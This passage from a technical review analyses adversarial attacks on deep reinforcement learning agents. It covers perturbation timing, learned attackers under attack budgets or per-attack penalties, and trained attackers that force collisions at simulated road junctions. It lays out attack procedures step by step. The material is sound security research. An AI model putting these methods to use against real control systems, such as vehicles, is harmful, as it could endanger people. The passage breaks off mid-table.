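Qu and colleagues set one cutoff, which determined how many frames were attacked. They didn't look for the smallest number of attacks that would defeat each agent, so the difference between 6 frames and 27 doesn't show that the DQN agent was easier to fool.

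For DQN, the entropy depends on the scale of the rewards, because a softmax converts action values to probabilities. If the action values are 1.0, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, the softmax gives about 0.27, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.24. The entropy is above 0.99, and almost any cutoff would skip the frame. If the game's rewards were 100 times as large, the values would be 100, 90, 90 and 90. The agent would rank its actions the same way, but the entropy would be about 0.001 and almost any cutoff would select the frame.

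This fits the results in Pong and Seaquest, where the DQN agents' scores barely changed until the cutoff was close to 1. Qu and colleagues also attribute this to the conversion, which left few frames below the cutoff. Lin and colleagues' preference gap has the same problem because it also uses a softmax for DQN. An attacker could make the comparison fairer by choosing a separate cutoff for each victim so that all of them face the same number of attacks.

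The softmax conversion keeps the actions in the same order, so a positive score still means that the top-ranked action has changed.

### Does a changed action always lower the return?

The genetic algorithm tries to change the victim's action, but its score does not measure the resulting damage. Qu and colleagues justify this by arguing from Bellman's principle of optimality that any departure from the victim's chosen actions must reduce its return.

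That would be true if the victim played perfectly and always had a single best action. For an optimal victim, the loss from switching to another action $a'$, $Q(s,o)-Q(s,a')$, can't be negative, but it can be zero. Qu and colleagues point out that it is close to zero in Pong when the ball is far from the paddle. A trained agent is rarely perfect, so an attack may accidentally correct one of its mistakes.

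Outside games, *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning based Energy Management Systems* (2020) attacked an agent that manages energy use in electric delivery vehicles. The attacks reduced the agent's average performance over 52 trips, but according to the paper, this does not guarantee a worse result on every trip.

Early stopping makes harmless changes more likely. The search accepts the first perturbation that makes any other action the victim's top choice, and the easiest action to promote is often its second choice. Suppose a Pong agent gives 0.60 to one "up" action, 0.35 to the other "up" action and splits the remaining 0.05 evenly among the rest. The search could succeed by switching between the two "up" actions, and the paddle would move as before. The entropy is about 0.50, so a cutoff of 0.2 would skip this frame, but the higher cutoffs in the experiments would include it.

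The large drops in score show that changed actions were harmful overall. But when an attacker has only a few attacks, a harmless change wastes one of them. The attacker could choose a damaging action in advance, as Lin and colleagues do, and score each candidate perturbation by that action's probability minus the highest probability of any other action. This would probably take more queries, because fewer perturbations would count as a success.

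### The attack as a test for optimisation algorithms

Later researchers have used the same problem to compare evolutionary algorithms. Hou, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Theory and Practice*, studied algorithms that reuse solutions from earlier problems. They picked a target frame in each of three games and gave the algorithms solutions for 1,000 other frames, of which 4%, 14% or 24% were closely related to the target. Each algorithm attacked an ACKTR agent and could change four pixels, so it had to choose 12 numbers.

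The table gives the number of generations before the score first became positive, with the range across the three shares of related frames. EKT places old solutions in the first generation, much like a warm start. AMTEA and sTrEO build statistical models of the old solutions and use them throughout the search.

| Game | Plain genetic algorithm | EKT | AMTEA | sTrEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 49–69 | 33–44 | 9–15 | 8–13 |
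| Q\*bert | 40–45 | 30–37 | 7–15 | 6–17 |
| Seaquest | 85–86, with no success in one setting | 43–57 | 5 | 5 |

The plain genetic algorithm ignores the other 1,000 frames, so the differences within its column must be due to chance. The advantage of AMTEA and sTrEO is far larger than those differences. However, both took longer than the plain algorithm to complete 1,000 evaluations, which matters if the attacker has to finish before the frame disappears.

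The plain algorithm's results also suggest that Qu and colleagues' limit of 400 evaluations is tight. With ten candidates per generation, it allows about 40 generations, and the plain algorithm usually needed more. Hou and colleagues used larger mutations, so their results may not carry over exactly.

The benchmark tests only the search for pixels. The frame is fixed in advance, and an attack succeeds if it changes the victim's action, whether or not the victim loses any return.

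### Evolving the schedule itself

An attacker with a simulator could also use a genetic algorithm to search the possible attack schedules. Each candidate would be a set of $N$ time steps, and its score would be the victim's return in a simulated episode with attacks at those steps.

For three attacks on a 400-step drive, the search might work as follows:

1. The attacker generates 50 random sets of three steps, such as {12, 40, 64}.
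2. It simulates a whole episode for each set and records the victim's return. If the environment is random, it averages over several episodes.
3. It keeps the ten sets with the lowest returns.
4. For crossover, it pools the steps from two of these sets and draws three from the pool. Crossing {12, 40, 64} with {40, 90, 130} might give {40, 64, 130}. Drawing three distinct steps keeps every new set within the budget.
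5. For mutation, it moves one attack by a few steps or to a random place in the episode.

Fifty generations would take about 2,500 episodes, or a million time steps, compared with 10.6 million episodes to try every schedule. The attacker would also have to choose which actions to induce. It could include them in each candidate schedule and impose them directly in the simulator, then search for pixel changes that induce them only after finding a good schedule. Some of those actions might prove impossible to induce.

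Nobody seems to have published such an attack. Schott and colleagues' survey lists threshold rules, a method that collects statistics over warm-up episodes, and Sun and colleagues' two attacks, but no evolutionary search over time steps. Dong and colleagues' October 2026 survey, co-written by Ong, who also worked on the original pixel attack, covers evolved perturbations, prompts, documents and environment states, but not evolved attack schedules. Researchers have evolved attackers against teams of agents, but those attackers are policies, not lists of time steps.

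Two other methods are similar. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) uses a genetic algorithm to search for episodes in which the agent is likely to fail. Each candidate is a whole episode. The search tests whether the agent is safe to deploy, so no attacker chooses when to interfere. *AdvNav* (2026) attacks agents that navigate by following written instructions. It scores candidates partly by how far they push the agent off its route, but the candidates are patterns of image noise.

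Scoring whole episodes would let a schedule search detect attacks that work only in combination. In the earlier driving example, attacking at both C and D causes a crash that loses the agent 10 points, while attacking at both A and B loses it 2. But the scores don't guide the search towards C and D, because pairing A or B with C or D loses the agent only 1 point. Selection would therefore favour A and B until crossover or mutation happened to put C and D together. In a 400-step drive with one such pair, a random pair of steps would have a 1 in 79,800 chance of being the right one. Including some sets of consecutive steps in the first generation would help when the best attacks are bursts.

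The search fixes the schedule in advance, so it is best suited to repeatable episodes, where it could also show how much more damage an attacker could do than with the threshold rules. For a live attack in a random environment, the attacker could instead evolve a separate entropy cutoff for each number of attacks left. A budget of three would require only three cutoffs, and the attacker could still respond to what happens in the game.

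## How is an attacker trained to decide when to attack?

An attacker can also learn its timing by reinforcement learning, with the victim as part of its environment. It plays many episodes against the victim, tries attacks at different moments, and gradually learns to favour the decisions that most reduce the victim's return. Once trained, it decides immediately from the current state, without a dynamics model or search.

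If a learned attacker's only reward is the victim's loss, it has little incentive to limit its attacks. Some researchers set a hard cap of $N$ attacks. Others subtract a penalty from the attacker's reward for each attack.

### A hard cap: the antagonist attack

Sun and colleagues designed the antagonist attack to avoid the hand-made measure of danger that their critical-point attack needs. The attacker trains a second neural network, the antagonist, which takes in the state and outputs a number $p$ and an induced action $a'$. Each training step goes as follows:

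1. The antagonist receives the state $s_t$ and outputs $p_t$ and $a'_t$.
2. If $p_t$ is above 0.5 and the antagonist has made fewer than $N$ attacks in this episode, the attacker uses C&W to make the victim take $a'_t$, and the count goes up by one. Otherwise the victim sees the true state.
3. The victim acts, and the environment returns a reward and the next state.
4. The antagonist receives the negative of the victim's reward and uses it to update its network.

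The antagonist learns from the negative of the victim's reward instead of a danger measure, so it needs no information about balls or paddles in Pong. When the Pong agent misses the ball and gets −1, the antagonist gets +1.

Sun and colleagues trained a separate antagonist for each cap from one to five and averaged their test results over 20 random seeds. They tested the attack on Pong, Breakout, and four robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The table shows how many attacks it took to reduce the return sharply.

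| Task | Attacks needed |
|---|---|
| Pong | 3 per ball |
| Breakout | 3 per ball |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | 1 |
| InvertedPendulum (a cart that balances a pole) | 2 |
| Walker2d (a two-legged walker) | 3 |
| HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner) | 5 |

In the Atari games, the antagonist needed fewer attacks than the strategically-timed attack but one more than the critical-point attack. Sun and colleagues attribute the extra attack to the antagonist having to explore without any knowledge of the game.

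The robot results are harder to judge because there was no threshold rule for continuous actions to compare with, and Sun and colleagues don't report a test with attacks at random moments. A one-legged robot may fall after a single bad action at almost any point in its stride. If so, the Hopper result comes mostly from the choice of action and is weak evidence about timing. HalfCheetah needed the largest cap they tried.

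The antagonist's input also doesn't include how many attacks it has left. With $N=1$ this makes no difference, because the network's output has no effect once the attack is used. It may not matter much in a predictable episode either, since the antagonist can learn to attack at the same few states every time. But in a long game of Pong, similar positions recur, and the antagonist can't become more selective as its attacks run out. The missing count also muddles the training data, because the attacker keeps recording the antagonist's decisions to attack after the cap is reached, along with rewards that those decisions did not affect.

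### A price for each attack

Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness*, penalized the attacker for each attack. Their victims played CartPole, earning one point for every step they kept the pole up, to a maximum of 500. The attacker was a DQN agent that observed the state and the victim's intended action. At each step, it either did nothing or forced the action with the lowest value and lost one point. When the episode ended, it received 500 minus the victim's score.

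The attacker needed an average of 6.95 attacks to ruin a DQN victim, 7.72 for a PPO2 victim and 8.71 for an A2C victim, and each victim lost at least 488 points. The attacks came in a burst at the start of the episode, much like the jamming of the LQR on Pendulum and CartPole. A victim that loses 491 of its 500 points has kept the pole up for only about nine steps, so seven attacks cover nearly 80% of the steps that took place, although they would be sparse in a full 500-step episode.

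Behzadan and Hsu found that most of the attacks came in the first few time steps, and they say this contradicts Lin and colleagues' assumption that attacks work best near the end of an episode. I don't think it does, because these episodes were so short that the first few steps were also near the end.

The attacker didn't wait because the penalty for attacking was small. It loses one point per attack and gains one point for each step sooner the episode ends, so an attack that brings the fall forward by only two steps still raises its score.

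### Deep-Attack: a reward that counts attacks

In *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Pan and Cambria reward the attacker for both success and stealth. The attacker, Deep-Attack, is a DQN that sits between the environment and the victim. At each step, it chooses "None", which passes the observation on unchanged, or "Attack", which adds a perturbation. A standard method such as FGSM, PGD or C&W computes the perturbation, so the DQN learns only when to attack.

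The reward combines three quantities. The success rate $\sigma$ is the share of attacks that change the victim's action, the attack rate $\rho$ is the share of time steps attacked, and $L$ is the victim's loss of return, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score}=\tfrac12(\sigma-\rho)+\tfrac12 L .$$

In one of the paper's results, 98% of the attacks succeeded, the attacker struck at 4% of the steps, and the long-term component $L$ was 0.77. The score is then $0.5\times(0.98-0.04)+0.5\times 0.77=0.47+0.385$, or about 0.86.

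An attacker that never attacks scores 0, and one that destroys the whole return with a handful of attacks scores close to 1. Two very different attackers can both score 0.5. One attacks at every step, always succeeds and destroys the whole return, while the other makes a single successful attack that does no damage.

### Did it beat the threshold rule?

In Pong, with PGD perturbations, Deep-Attack, which learns when to attack, scored 0.98, while the strategically-timed attack scored 0.87. With FGSM perturbations, the two scored about the same, at 0.85 and 0.86 respectively.

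Deep-Attack's score of 0.98 with PGD means that it attacked at no more than about 5% of the steps and caused at least 95% of the possible loss, since $\sigma$ and $L$ can't exceed 1. This is close to the antagonist's result in Pong, where three attacks on one ball make up about 4.5% of a 67-step episode. A threshold rule that attacked at 25% of the steps, always succeeded and destroyed the whole return would score 0.875. The strategically-timed attack may therefore have done as much harm as Deep-Attack and lost points only for attacking more often.

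In that case, the size of the gap depends on the rule's cutoff. Raising the cutoff would reduce the number of attacks and could raise or lower the score. Deep-Attack did not have this problem because it was trained to maximise the same score that the paper used to compare the methods, which the threshold rule does not take into account. To make the comparison fair, a researcher could tune the cutoff for the best score, or plot the victim's return against the number of attacks for both methods.

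The equal weights are also arbitrary, and they penalize attacks only lightly. Suppose a game of Pong lasts 1,250 frames and $L$ measures the loss against the full 42-point range of scores. One more attack then subtracts $0.5/1250=0.0004$ from the attacker's total, while one more point lost by the agent adds $0.5/42\approx 0.012$. Leaving the success rate aside, the attacker still gains if it needs almost 30 attacks to make the agent lose a single point. Someone worried about detection would penalize attacks more heavily, which could change the ranking of the methods.

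Each figure is an average of only three tests, so the 0.01 difference with FGSM is best read as a tie. The 0.11 difference with PGD is more convincing, but it comes from one game and one perturbation method.

### Why did C&W do so badly?

With C&W perturbations, Deep-Attack scored only 0.15 in Pong, its worst result there. This is odd because Carlini and Wagner report that their attack fooled image classifiers on 100% of the images they tried. Sun and colleagues rely on that figure in using C&W for both of their attacks.

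A score of 0.15 means that $\sigma-\rho+L=0.30$. If every C&W perturbation had worked, $\sigma$ would be 1, so the attacker would have attacked at 70% of the steps or more while the victim lost at most 30% of its return. Such a small loss from so many attacks is hard to believe in Pong, where a few wrong moves lose a point. It is much more likely that most of the perturbations failed to change the victim's action.

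One likely cause is that C&W stops just past the point where the victim's choice flips, while FGSM often goes well past it. With such a small margin, any later disturbance to the image, such as rounding the pixel values, may return the victim to its original action. Failures are also common if the victim samples its actions from their probabilities. C&W can be set to produce "high-confidence" examples that go further past the flipping point, but these require a larger change to the image.

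Cutting the search short to get through millions of training steps will sometimes also leave the attacker with a perturbation that doesn't work yet.

Unreliable perturbations could then worsen the timing too. If most attacks fail, the DQN gets little reward for attacking at the right moment and may never learn which moments are good. The low score could therefore come partly from the perturbations themselves and partly from poorly learned timing.

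C&W may still be suitable for attacking agents. Sun and colleagues' attackers caused large losses with one to five C&W perturbations, which would hardly be possible if most of them failed. But their 100% figure comes from image classification, and they don't report how often a single perturbation succeeded against their agents. That rate matters because, with a cap of three perturbations, each failure wastes a third of the budget.

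### What a penalty can and cannot control

Hu and Zhang (2022), in *Sparse Adversarial Attack in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, spell out how a cap and a penalty are related. Their attacker changes the actions of units in the strategy game StarCraft II. They first state the problem with a hard cap of $N$ changed actions, then replace the cap with a charge of $\lambda$ for each one:

$$\min\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t+\lambda\times(\text{number of attacks})\Big].$$

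They do this because they would have to tune $N$ anyway and they only want to find out whether a few attacks can do serious harm.

The penalty also makes the attacker's decision simpler. Let $U(s)$ be the lowest total of return and penalties that the attacker can reach from state $s$. In the notation of the budgeted recursion,

$$U(s)=\min\Big\{r(s,\pi(s))+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[U(s'_\pi)],\;\;\min_{a'}\big(r(s,a')+\lambda+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[U(s'_{a'})]\big)\Big\}.$$

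The attacker should strike when the damage, including any that follows later, is more than the penalty $\lambda$. This threshold is constant, unlike the cutoff under a hard cap, so the attacker doesn't have to know how many attacks it has made. A penalty therefore suits an attacker like the antagonist, which can't see its count, better than a cap does.

The drawback is that a penalty can't be set to produce every number of attacks. In the earlier driving example, the most damage an attacker can do is 1 point with one attack, 10 with two, 11 with three and 12 with four. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the attacker does best to use all four. If $\lambda$ is between 1 and 5, it uses two, and above 5 it doesn't attack at all. A single attack is never the best choice, and three is a best choice only at $\lambda=1$, where it ties with two and four. Limiting the attacker to one or three attacks would therefore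 require a cap.

In Hu and Zhang's results, the penalty only loosely controls the number of attacks. The names below are game maps, and the attacker controlled one unit on each.

| Map | Change in $\lambda$ | Change in average attacks per game |
|---|---|---|
| 3m | 1 to 5 | 4.3 to 3.5 |
| 2s3z | 0.1 to 1 | 11.3 to 10.5 |
| 3s_vs_4z | 0.01 to 0.1 | 22.3 to 11.8 |

Increasing the penalty tenfold removed less than one attack per game on 2s3z, but almost half of the attacks on 3s_vs_4z. Three training runs on 3s_vs_4z with $\lambda=0.1$ that differed only in their random seeds produced attackers that averaged 9.4, 10.1 and 16.0 attacks.

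Haroon and colleagues describe their jamming penalty as a way to cover the range of possible attack budgets. They trained attackers with seven penalty weights between 0.01 and 10. On Pendulum, the attackers jammed almost continuously at every weight. The penalty had more effect on CartPole, where attackers trained with the highest weight blocked between 52% and 80% of the time steps against the three learned controllers.

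A penalty for attacking also has to be large enough, relative to the attacker's other rewards, to affect what it learns. Haroon and colleagues initially gave their attacker a bonus of 1,000 for causing a crash, equal in size to the controllers' own crash penalty. They found that this was at least 100 times the difference in penalty between jamming all the time and jamming half the time. The bonus dominated the DQN's value estimates, which no longer distinguished worthwhile jams from wasted ones. They reduced it to 100, which still made causing a crash the attacker's main goal.

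Behzadan and Hsu tried to enforce a budget of five attacks with a penalty. In a second version of their attack, the attacker loses one point for each of the first five attacks and five points for each further attack. With five attacks, the DQN victim lost 462.5 points, the PPO2 victim 268.2 and the A2C victim 224. But in the version without a budget, the A2C victim lost about 488 points to an average of 8.7 attacks. By going from five attacks to nine, the attacker would lose 20 points and gain more than 260, so an attacker that maximises its reward should exceed the budget. They could enforce the budget by forbidding the sixth attack, as Sun and colleagues do, or by setting a penalty larger than any possible gain.

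A hard cap also limits the number of attacks in every episode, while a penalty affects only the average number. This difference matters if a defender raises the alarm after a fixed number of suspicious inputs.

### Timing alone, or timing and action?

Deep-Attack decides only when to attack, whereas the antagonist also chooses which action to induce. Learning the timing alone is easier, because the attacker has two options at each step however many actions the victim has. *Strategically-timed State-Observation Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) also trains a policy only for the timing, in continuous control tasks, and computes the perturbations with a fixed method. In its experiments, this did more damage than attacking at every step.

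Attacking only at selected steps can do more damage than attacking at every step with the same fixed perturbation method. At some steps the method will push the victim towards a harmless action or even a better one, and a timing policy can learn to skip those steps.

However, fixing which action the attacker induces can rule out the best attack. In Hu and Zhang's example game, the victim has three actions at each step and gets its only reward at the end. At one step, the three actions lead to 50, 49 and 48 points if the victim plays perfectly from then on. An attacker that always induces the lowest-valued action picks the one worth 48, after which a second attack can't push the result below 0. The action worth 49 looks less harmful, but it leads to a final step where one more attack leaves the victim with −100. An attacker that can induce only the lowest-valued action can't reach that result,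 however well its timing is trained. One that learns both the timing and the action can find this pair of attacks if it tries them during training.

### What each attacker has to know

All of these attackers train against the victim, or a copy of it, before the real attack. They differ in how much they train and in what else they need.

| Attacker | What it learns to choose | What it needs from the victim | Training |
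|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Timing and action | Weights, for C&W | 8 million frames per robot task |
| *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* | Timing | Weights, for the perturbation | Up to 10 million steps |
| Behzadan and Hsu | Timing | Action values, or an imitation of them | Up to 100,000 steps |
| Hu and Zhang | Timing and action | Intended actions, and control over them | Same settings as the victim's own training |
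| Haroon and colleagues | Timing and length of jamming | No weights, only the state of the controlled system | Up to 25,000 episodes |

The amount of training depends mostly on the task. CartPole's state is four numbers and an Atari game's is a stack of images, so we can't infer much about which method learns faster from the difference between 100,000 and 10 million training steps. Haroon and colleagues' attackers usually reached their best performance in about the first 10% of the 25,000 training episodes.

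The attacker needs the victim's weights only to compute the perturbations. The antagonist's network uses states and rewards, which an attacker can get from a simulator. In training, the attacker could make the victim take the intended action directly and use C&W only in the real attack. This would save a lot of computation, since 8 million frames would otherwise require 40,000 C&W searches if every episode lasted 1,000 steps and included five attacks. But the antagonist would then learn as if every perturbation succeeded, and it might choose moments when C&W often fails.

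The antagonist shifts computation from the attack to the training beforehand. At each time step it makes one pass through its network, while the critical-point attack has to run a search. However, the critical-point attack can switch to a new danger measure or a different number of attacks without retraining its dynamics model. The antagonist has to be retrained for each cap on the number of attacks, and an attacker trained with a penalty has to be retrained for each penalty weight. Haroon and colleagues trained 84 attackers for each of their three systems to cover seven weights, four controllers and three random seeds. If an attacker also worked on other victims, one training run could serve several of them, and Li, Pan and Cambria tested Deep-Attack for this kind of transfer.

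## Why is a rarely acting attacker hard to train, and what helps?

An attacker that can strike only five times in an episode makes few decisions that matter, so it learns little from most of its training data. Sun and colleagues train their antagonist attack under such a cap without addressing this problem. Later methods address it by changing what the attacker observes, which steps it learns from, and how it updates its choices of when to strike and which action to induce.

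### Most steps teach the attacker nothing

Suppose a car reaches a busy junction at step 17 of a 30-step drive, and the attacker can attack only five times. Before training, the attacker randomly chooses "attack" at about half of all steps, so on average it makes its fifth attack at step 10. It still has an attack left at step 17 in only about 4% of episodes, so it almost never learns what an attack at the junction would do. After the fifth attack, it keeps choosing between "attack" and "leave alone" until the drive ends, but its choices have no effect.

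Fan and colleagues say in *Sharpening the Spear* that this lack of exploration is the main drawback of an attack budget and often makes training unstable. The problem is worse when the attacker is rewarded only for a crash, because an episode without a crash doesn't show which attacks came close to causing one.

One simple remedy is to make the untrained attacker attack less often. If it starts by attacking at one step in six, it still has an attack left at step 17 in about 89% of episodes. But it will then rarely try attacks that work only in combination, because it attacks at two given neighbouring steps in about one episode in 36, instead of one in four.

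Haroon and colleagues had a simple rule for predicting when a jam would do immediate harm, but they chose not to restrict their jammer to those moments, because some jams that do no immediate harm are needed to push the system away from its balance point.

### What the attacker needs to see

The state in the budgeted recursion includes the number of attacks left, and a trained attacker needs that number as an input too. Suppose the car is about to enter the junction. The attacker can cause a crash 90% of the time if it has one attack left, but the car crashes only 2% of the time if it has none. If both situations are equally common in training and the attacker's input doesn't include the number of attacks left, its critic (the network that predicts future reward) learns to predict a 46% chance of a crash in both.

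That error spreads to earlier decisions. One step before the junction, wasting the last attack lowers the chance of a crash from 90% to 2%, but the critic predicts 46% either way. The attacker can still learn from how each episode ends, but those outcomes are noisy, so it needs many more episodes to detect the difference.

Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Less is More*, therefore tell their attacker how many attacks it has left and which action the victim is about to take. In principle, the victim's action adds no information, since a fixed victim's action follows from the state, but including it means the attacker doesn't have to learn to predict the victim.

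### Separate policies for timing and action

*Attacking Deep Reinforcement Learning with Decoupled Adversarial Policy* (Mo, Tang, Li and Yuan, 2022) splits the attacker into a switch policy, which decides whether to attack, and a lure policy, which chooses the action to induce.

Separating when to attack from which action to induce matters because an attacker that learns both at once chooses an action to induce at every step, even when it doesn't attack. If it can attack at most five times in 30 steps, at least 25 of those actions are never used. An ordinary training algorithm still learns from the unused actions, and if the car later crashes, it makes them more likely, as though they had helped. Over many episodes these changes roughly cancel out, but they add noise to the few updates for actions that were used.

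Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, adopt Mo and colleagues' solution and spell it out for proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO makes a decision more likely if it turned out better than the critic expected, and less likely if it turned out worse. To prevent sudden changes, it compares the decision's new probability with its old one and stops pushing once the ratio has moved about 20% in the intended direction. Wei and colleagues compute a separate ratio for each policy and maximise

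$$J = J_{\text{switch}} + x_t\,J_{\text{lure}},$$

where $x_t$ is 1 if the attacker struck at step $t$ and 0 otherwise. The lure policy therefore learns only from steps at which its choice reached the victim, while the switch policy learns from every step.

Separate ratios also keep a change in one policy from blocking updates to the other. Suppose the attacker waited at some step and waiting turned out well, but an earlier update has since made the unused induced action 25% more likely. With a joint ratio, that change alone exceeds the 20% limit, so PPO stops raising the probability of the whole decision, including the wait. Separate ratios let PPO continue to make the wait more likely.

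The reasoning is sound, but Wei and colleagues don't compare this attacker with one trained on a joint ratio, so their experiments don't show how much the split helps.

Mo and colleagues also edit the recorded episodes by clipping and padding the trajectories. Clipping removes steps that would teach the attacker little, such as those after its last attack. Padding normally means filling out short sequences so a network can process them alongside longer ones. Fan and colleagues describe both as ways to reduce the effect of attacking so rarely, and keep the clipping in their own attack.

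### Perturbations computed in advance

Mo and colleagues build a database of universal perturbations in advance so that the attacker doesn't have to run a slow C&W search for each attack. A universal perturbation is a fixed pattern that has the desired effect on almost any input. Once the lure policy chooses an action, the attacker looks up a pattern and adds it to the observation, which is fast enough to do in real time.

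Matching patterns to actions is an older idea. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) describes an attack by Hussenot and colleagues that uses a different universal perturbation for each action to make the victim follow a policy the attacker chooses. For an Atari game, an attacker with one pattern per action would need to store at most 18 patterns.

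According to Fan and colleagues, Mo and colleagues' patterns induce the chosen action with 100% probability. This reliability should also help the switch policy learn when to attack. If a perturbation fails, a good moment can look like a bad one, and an attacker that acts only a few times per episode needs many episodes to correct that mistake.

The approach is harder to use on a simulated car because acceleration varies continuously, so there is no short list of actions to prepare for. Fan and colleagues say this is why they compute each perturbation during the drive.

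### Forcing a crash at a left turn

Fan and colleagues attack a car that has to turn left across traffic at a junction without traffic lights, in the traffic simulator SUMO. The victim controls only the car's acceleration. It observes the car's own speed and direction and the positions and movements of the six nearest vehicles. An episode lasts at most 30 steps. At each step of training:

1. The attacker receives the state, the number of attacks left and the victim's intended action.
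2. It outputs a switch value between −1 and 1 and an acceleration that it wants the victim to choose.
3. If the switch value is positive and the attacker has attacks left, it computes a perturbation meant to induce that acceleration. Otherwise the victim sees the true state.
4. The victim acts. The attacker receives a reward of 1 if the car collides and 0 if it does not.
5. If the attacker has just used its last attack, the episode ends at once. This is the trajectory clipping.

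The attacker is rewarded for causing collisions because one trained to minimise the victim's return might learn to slow the car down instead. The victim earns up to 1 point per step for speed and loses only 1 point for a collision. One victim still averaged about 16 points under attack, down from about 26, even though the car collided in 96% of episodes. A car that never moved would earn 0, so the attack that reduced return the most would keep the car parked.

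Fan and colleagues tested victims trained with three standard algorithms (PPO, SAC and TD3) and with FNI-RL, which is designed for safe driving. The table gives collision rates over 100 test episodes, with the average number of attacks in brackets. FGSM generates the perturbations, except in the last column, where the attacker replaces the victim's action directly.

| Victim | No attack | Random actions | Attack at every step | Limited attack | Limited attack, action replaced |
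|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10% | 46% (25.8) | 98% (17.4) | 96% (2.5) | 100% (1.6) |
| SAC | 0% | 47% (24.6) | 94% (20.1) | 88% (2.7) | 100% (3.9) |
| TD3 | 20% | 76% (22.2) | 100% (17.4) | 94% (2.0) | 94% (1.9) |
| FNI-RL | 2% | 49% (23.9) | 100% (16.7) | 94% (2.8) | 94% (2.8) |

With PGD perturbations, the limited attack caused collisions in 89% to 98% of episodes and used 2.1 to 3.4 attacks on average. Fan and colleagues summarise their results as collision rates above 90% within three attacks in most cases, where three is an average rather than a maximum. Five of the eight combinations of victim and perturbation method meet both conditions, counting one with a collision rate of exactly 90%.

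The limited attack caused nearly as many collisions as attacking at every step. For the PPO victim, the average speed and return imply that an episode lasted about 17 steps under constant attack and 18 or 19 under the limited attack. The constant attacker's 15 or so extra attacks made the crash happen only about one step sooner.

Replacing the action directly worked only slightly better than perturbing the observation, which suggests that the perturbations usually induced the action the attacker wanted. The random attacker is a weaker test of timing because it attacks at every step with randomly chosen actions, so it differs from the limited attacker in both timing and action. A comparison with an attacker that made three attacks at random moments, but used the trained policy to choose the induced actions, would have isolated the value of timing.

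Under the limited attack, collisions occurred in 64% to 84% of episodes in light traffic, compared with 88% to 98% in heavy traffic, presumably because there were fewer cars to hit. The attack did not cause all of these collisions, since the PPO victim crashed in 32% of light-traffic episodes without any attack. The attacker is rewarded for such crashes too.

### How much more efficient is it?

To compare attacks that strike at different rates, Fan and colleagues define attack efficiency as

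$$\text{efficiency}=\text{collision rate}\times e^{-0.05\,\times\,\text{average number of attacks}} .$$

Each extra attack lowers the score by about 5%. With FGSM against the PPO victim, the limited attack scores $0.96\times e^{-0.05\times 2.51}\approx 0.85$, which is 107% higher than the 0.41 for attacking at every step.

Fan and colleagues report a gain over unlimited attacks of at least 130% in all cases. This seems to refer to their averages for the three traffic densities, which are 131%, 141% and 160%. For individual victims at normal density, the gains calculated from their efficiency scores range from 85% to 232% and average about 120%, lower than the 160% they report.

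The formula also makes a large gain easy to achieve. An attacker that always causes a collision but needs 17 attacks scores 0.43, the same as one that causes a collision only half the time with three attacks. The collision rates and attack counts are more useful than the score, because the weight of 0.05 is a free choice.

### What clipping leaves out

Clipping removes the useless steps after the attacker has used up its budget, so more episodes fit into the same number of training steps. Fan and colleagues trained for 12,000 steps, which is enough for 400 full drives of 30 steps, or 1,200 clipped drives if the attacker uses up its budget at step 10 each time.

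But ending the episode at the last attack means that any later damage doesn't count toward the reward. If the last attack makes the car accelerate into the junction and the car hits another vehicle two steps later, the attacker gets no reward. Crashes in TORCS usually came after a similar delay, so an attacker limited to one attack would learn almost nothing there if its training episodes ended at that attack.

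In the budgeted recursion, the value of having no attacks left is the victim's ordinary state value, but clipping effectively replaces it with zero. A better version would let the drive continue after the last attack and add the later reward to that attack's reward, while leaving the remaining steps out of the training data. The attacker would then learn from the full effect of its last attack without training on decisions that don't matter.

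Early clipping may also explain why Fan and colleagues' attackers used so little of their budgets. Against the FNI-RL victim, attackers trained with budgets from 5 to 10 each averaged 2.6 to 3.6 attacks. An attacker that saves one attack keeps the episode going and can still be rewarded for a crash.

### Which of these changes help?

Fan and colleagues say that ablation studies, which remove one part of a method at a time, confirm the value of each component. In their experiments, they vary the budget and the traffic but never remove the clipping, the remaining budget or the victim's intended action, so we can't tell how much any of these three contributes.

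In the budget experiments, attackers trained with budgets of 5, 6 and 7 caused collisions in 86% of test episodes, while those trained with budgets of 9 and 10 did so in 94%. They made about three attacks on average in each case. Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger budget letting the attacker explore more situations in training. The gap is only eight episodes in 100, so some of it could be chance.

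If the explanation is right, an attacker should train with a large attack budget and then use a smaller one. Fan and colleagues partly tested this by capping the number of attacks trained attackers could make. With three or four attacks allowed, most attackers caused collisions in over 70% of episodes, and the rate rose with higher caps. Extra attacks help because some perturbations fail and the attacker has to try again.

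The attack probably needs more access to the victim than Fan and colleagues suggest. They call it black-box, but FGSM and PGD both need gradients, and they describe neither a substitute network nor a way to estimate gradients from queries. Their later paper, *Sharpening the Spear*, explicitly gives the perturbation method access to the victim's policy. The results are best read as white-box.

### Learning from earlier attackers

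A new attacker can also avoid random exploration by copying one that already works. Fan and colleagues do this in *Sharpening the Spear*, in three stages:

1. They record attacks by attackers trained with the method from *Less is More*. They keep only the successful episodes and discard many of the steps without an attack, which would otherwise swamp the rest.
2. They train an "expert" policy to imitate the recorded decisions.
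3. They train a new attacker with PPO, plus a penalty for choosing differently from the expert.

The expert may be poor in a new situation, so the weight of the penalty shrinks as the attacker improves:

$$\beta=\eta\,(R^*-\bar R)^{p}.$$

Here $R^*$ is the best possible return for the attacker, $\bar R$ is its recent average, and $\eta$ and $p$ are constants. With $\eta=1$ and $p=2$, the penalty weight is 0.36 for an attacker that causes a collision in 40% of episodes and 0.04 for one that does so in 80%. Fan and colleagues also stop rewarding the attacker for collisions that happen without an attack.

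They tested the method on the left turn and on merging onto a main road, with a budget of four attacks. The table shows the average collision rate ± standard deviation over five training runs.

| Victim and task | No expert | Expert with shrinking penalty |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, left turn | 55% ± 10 | 64% ± 10 |
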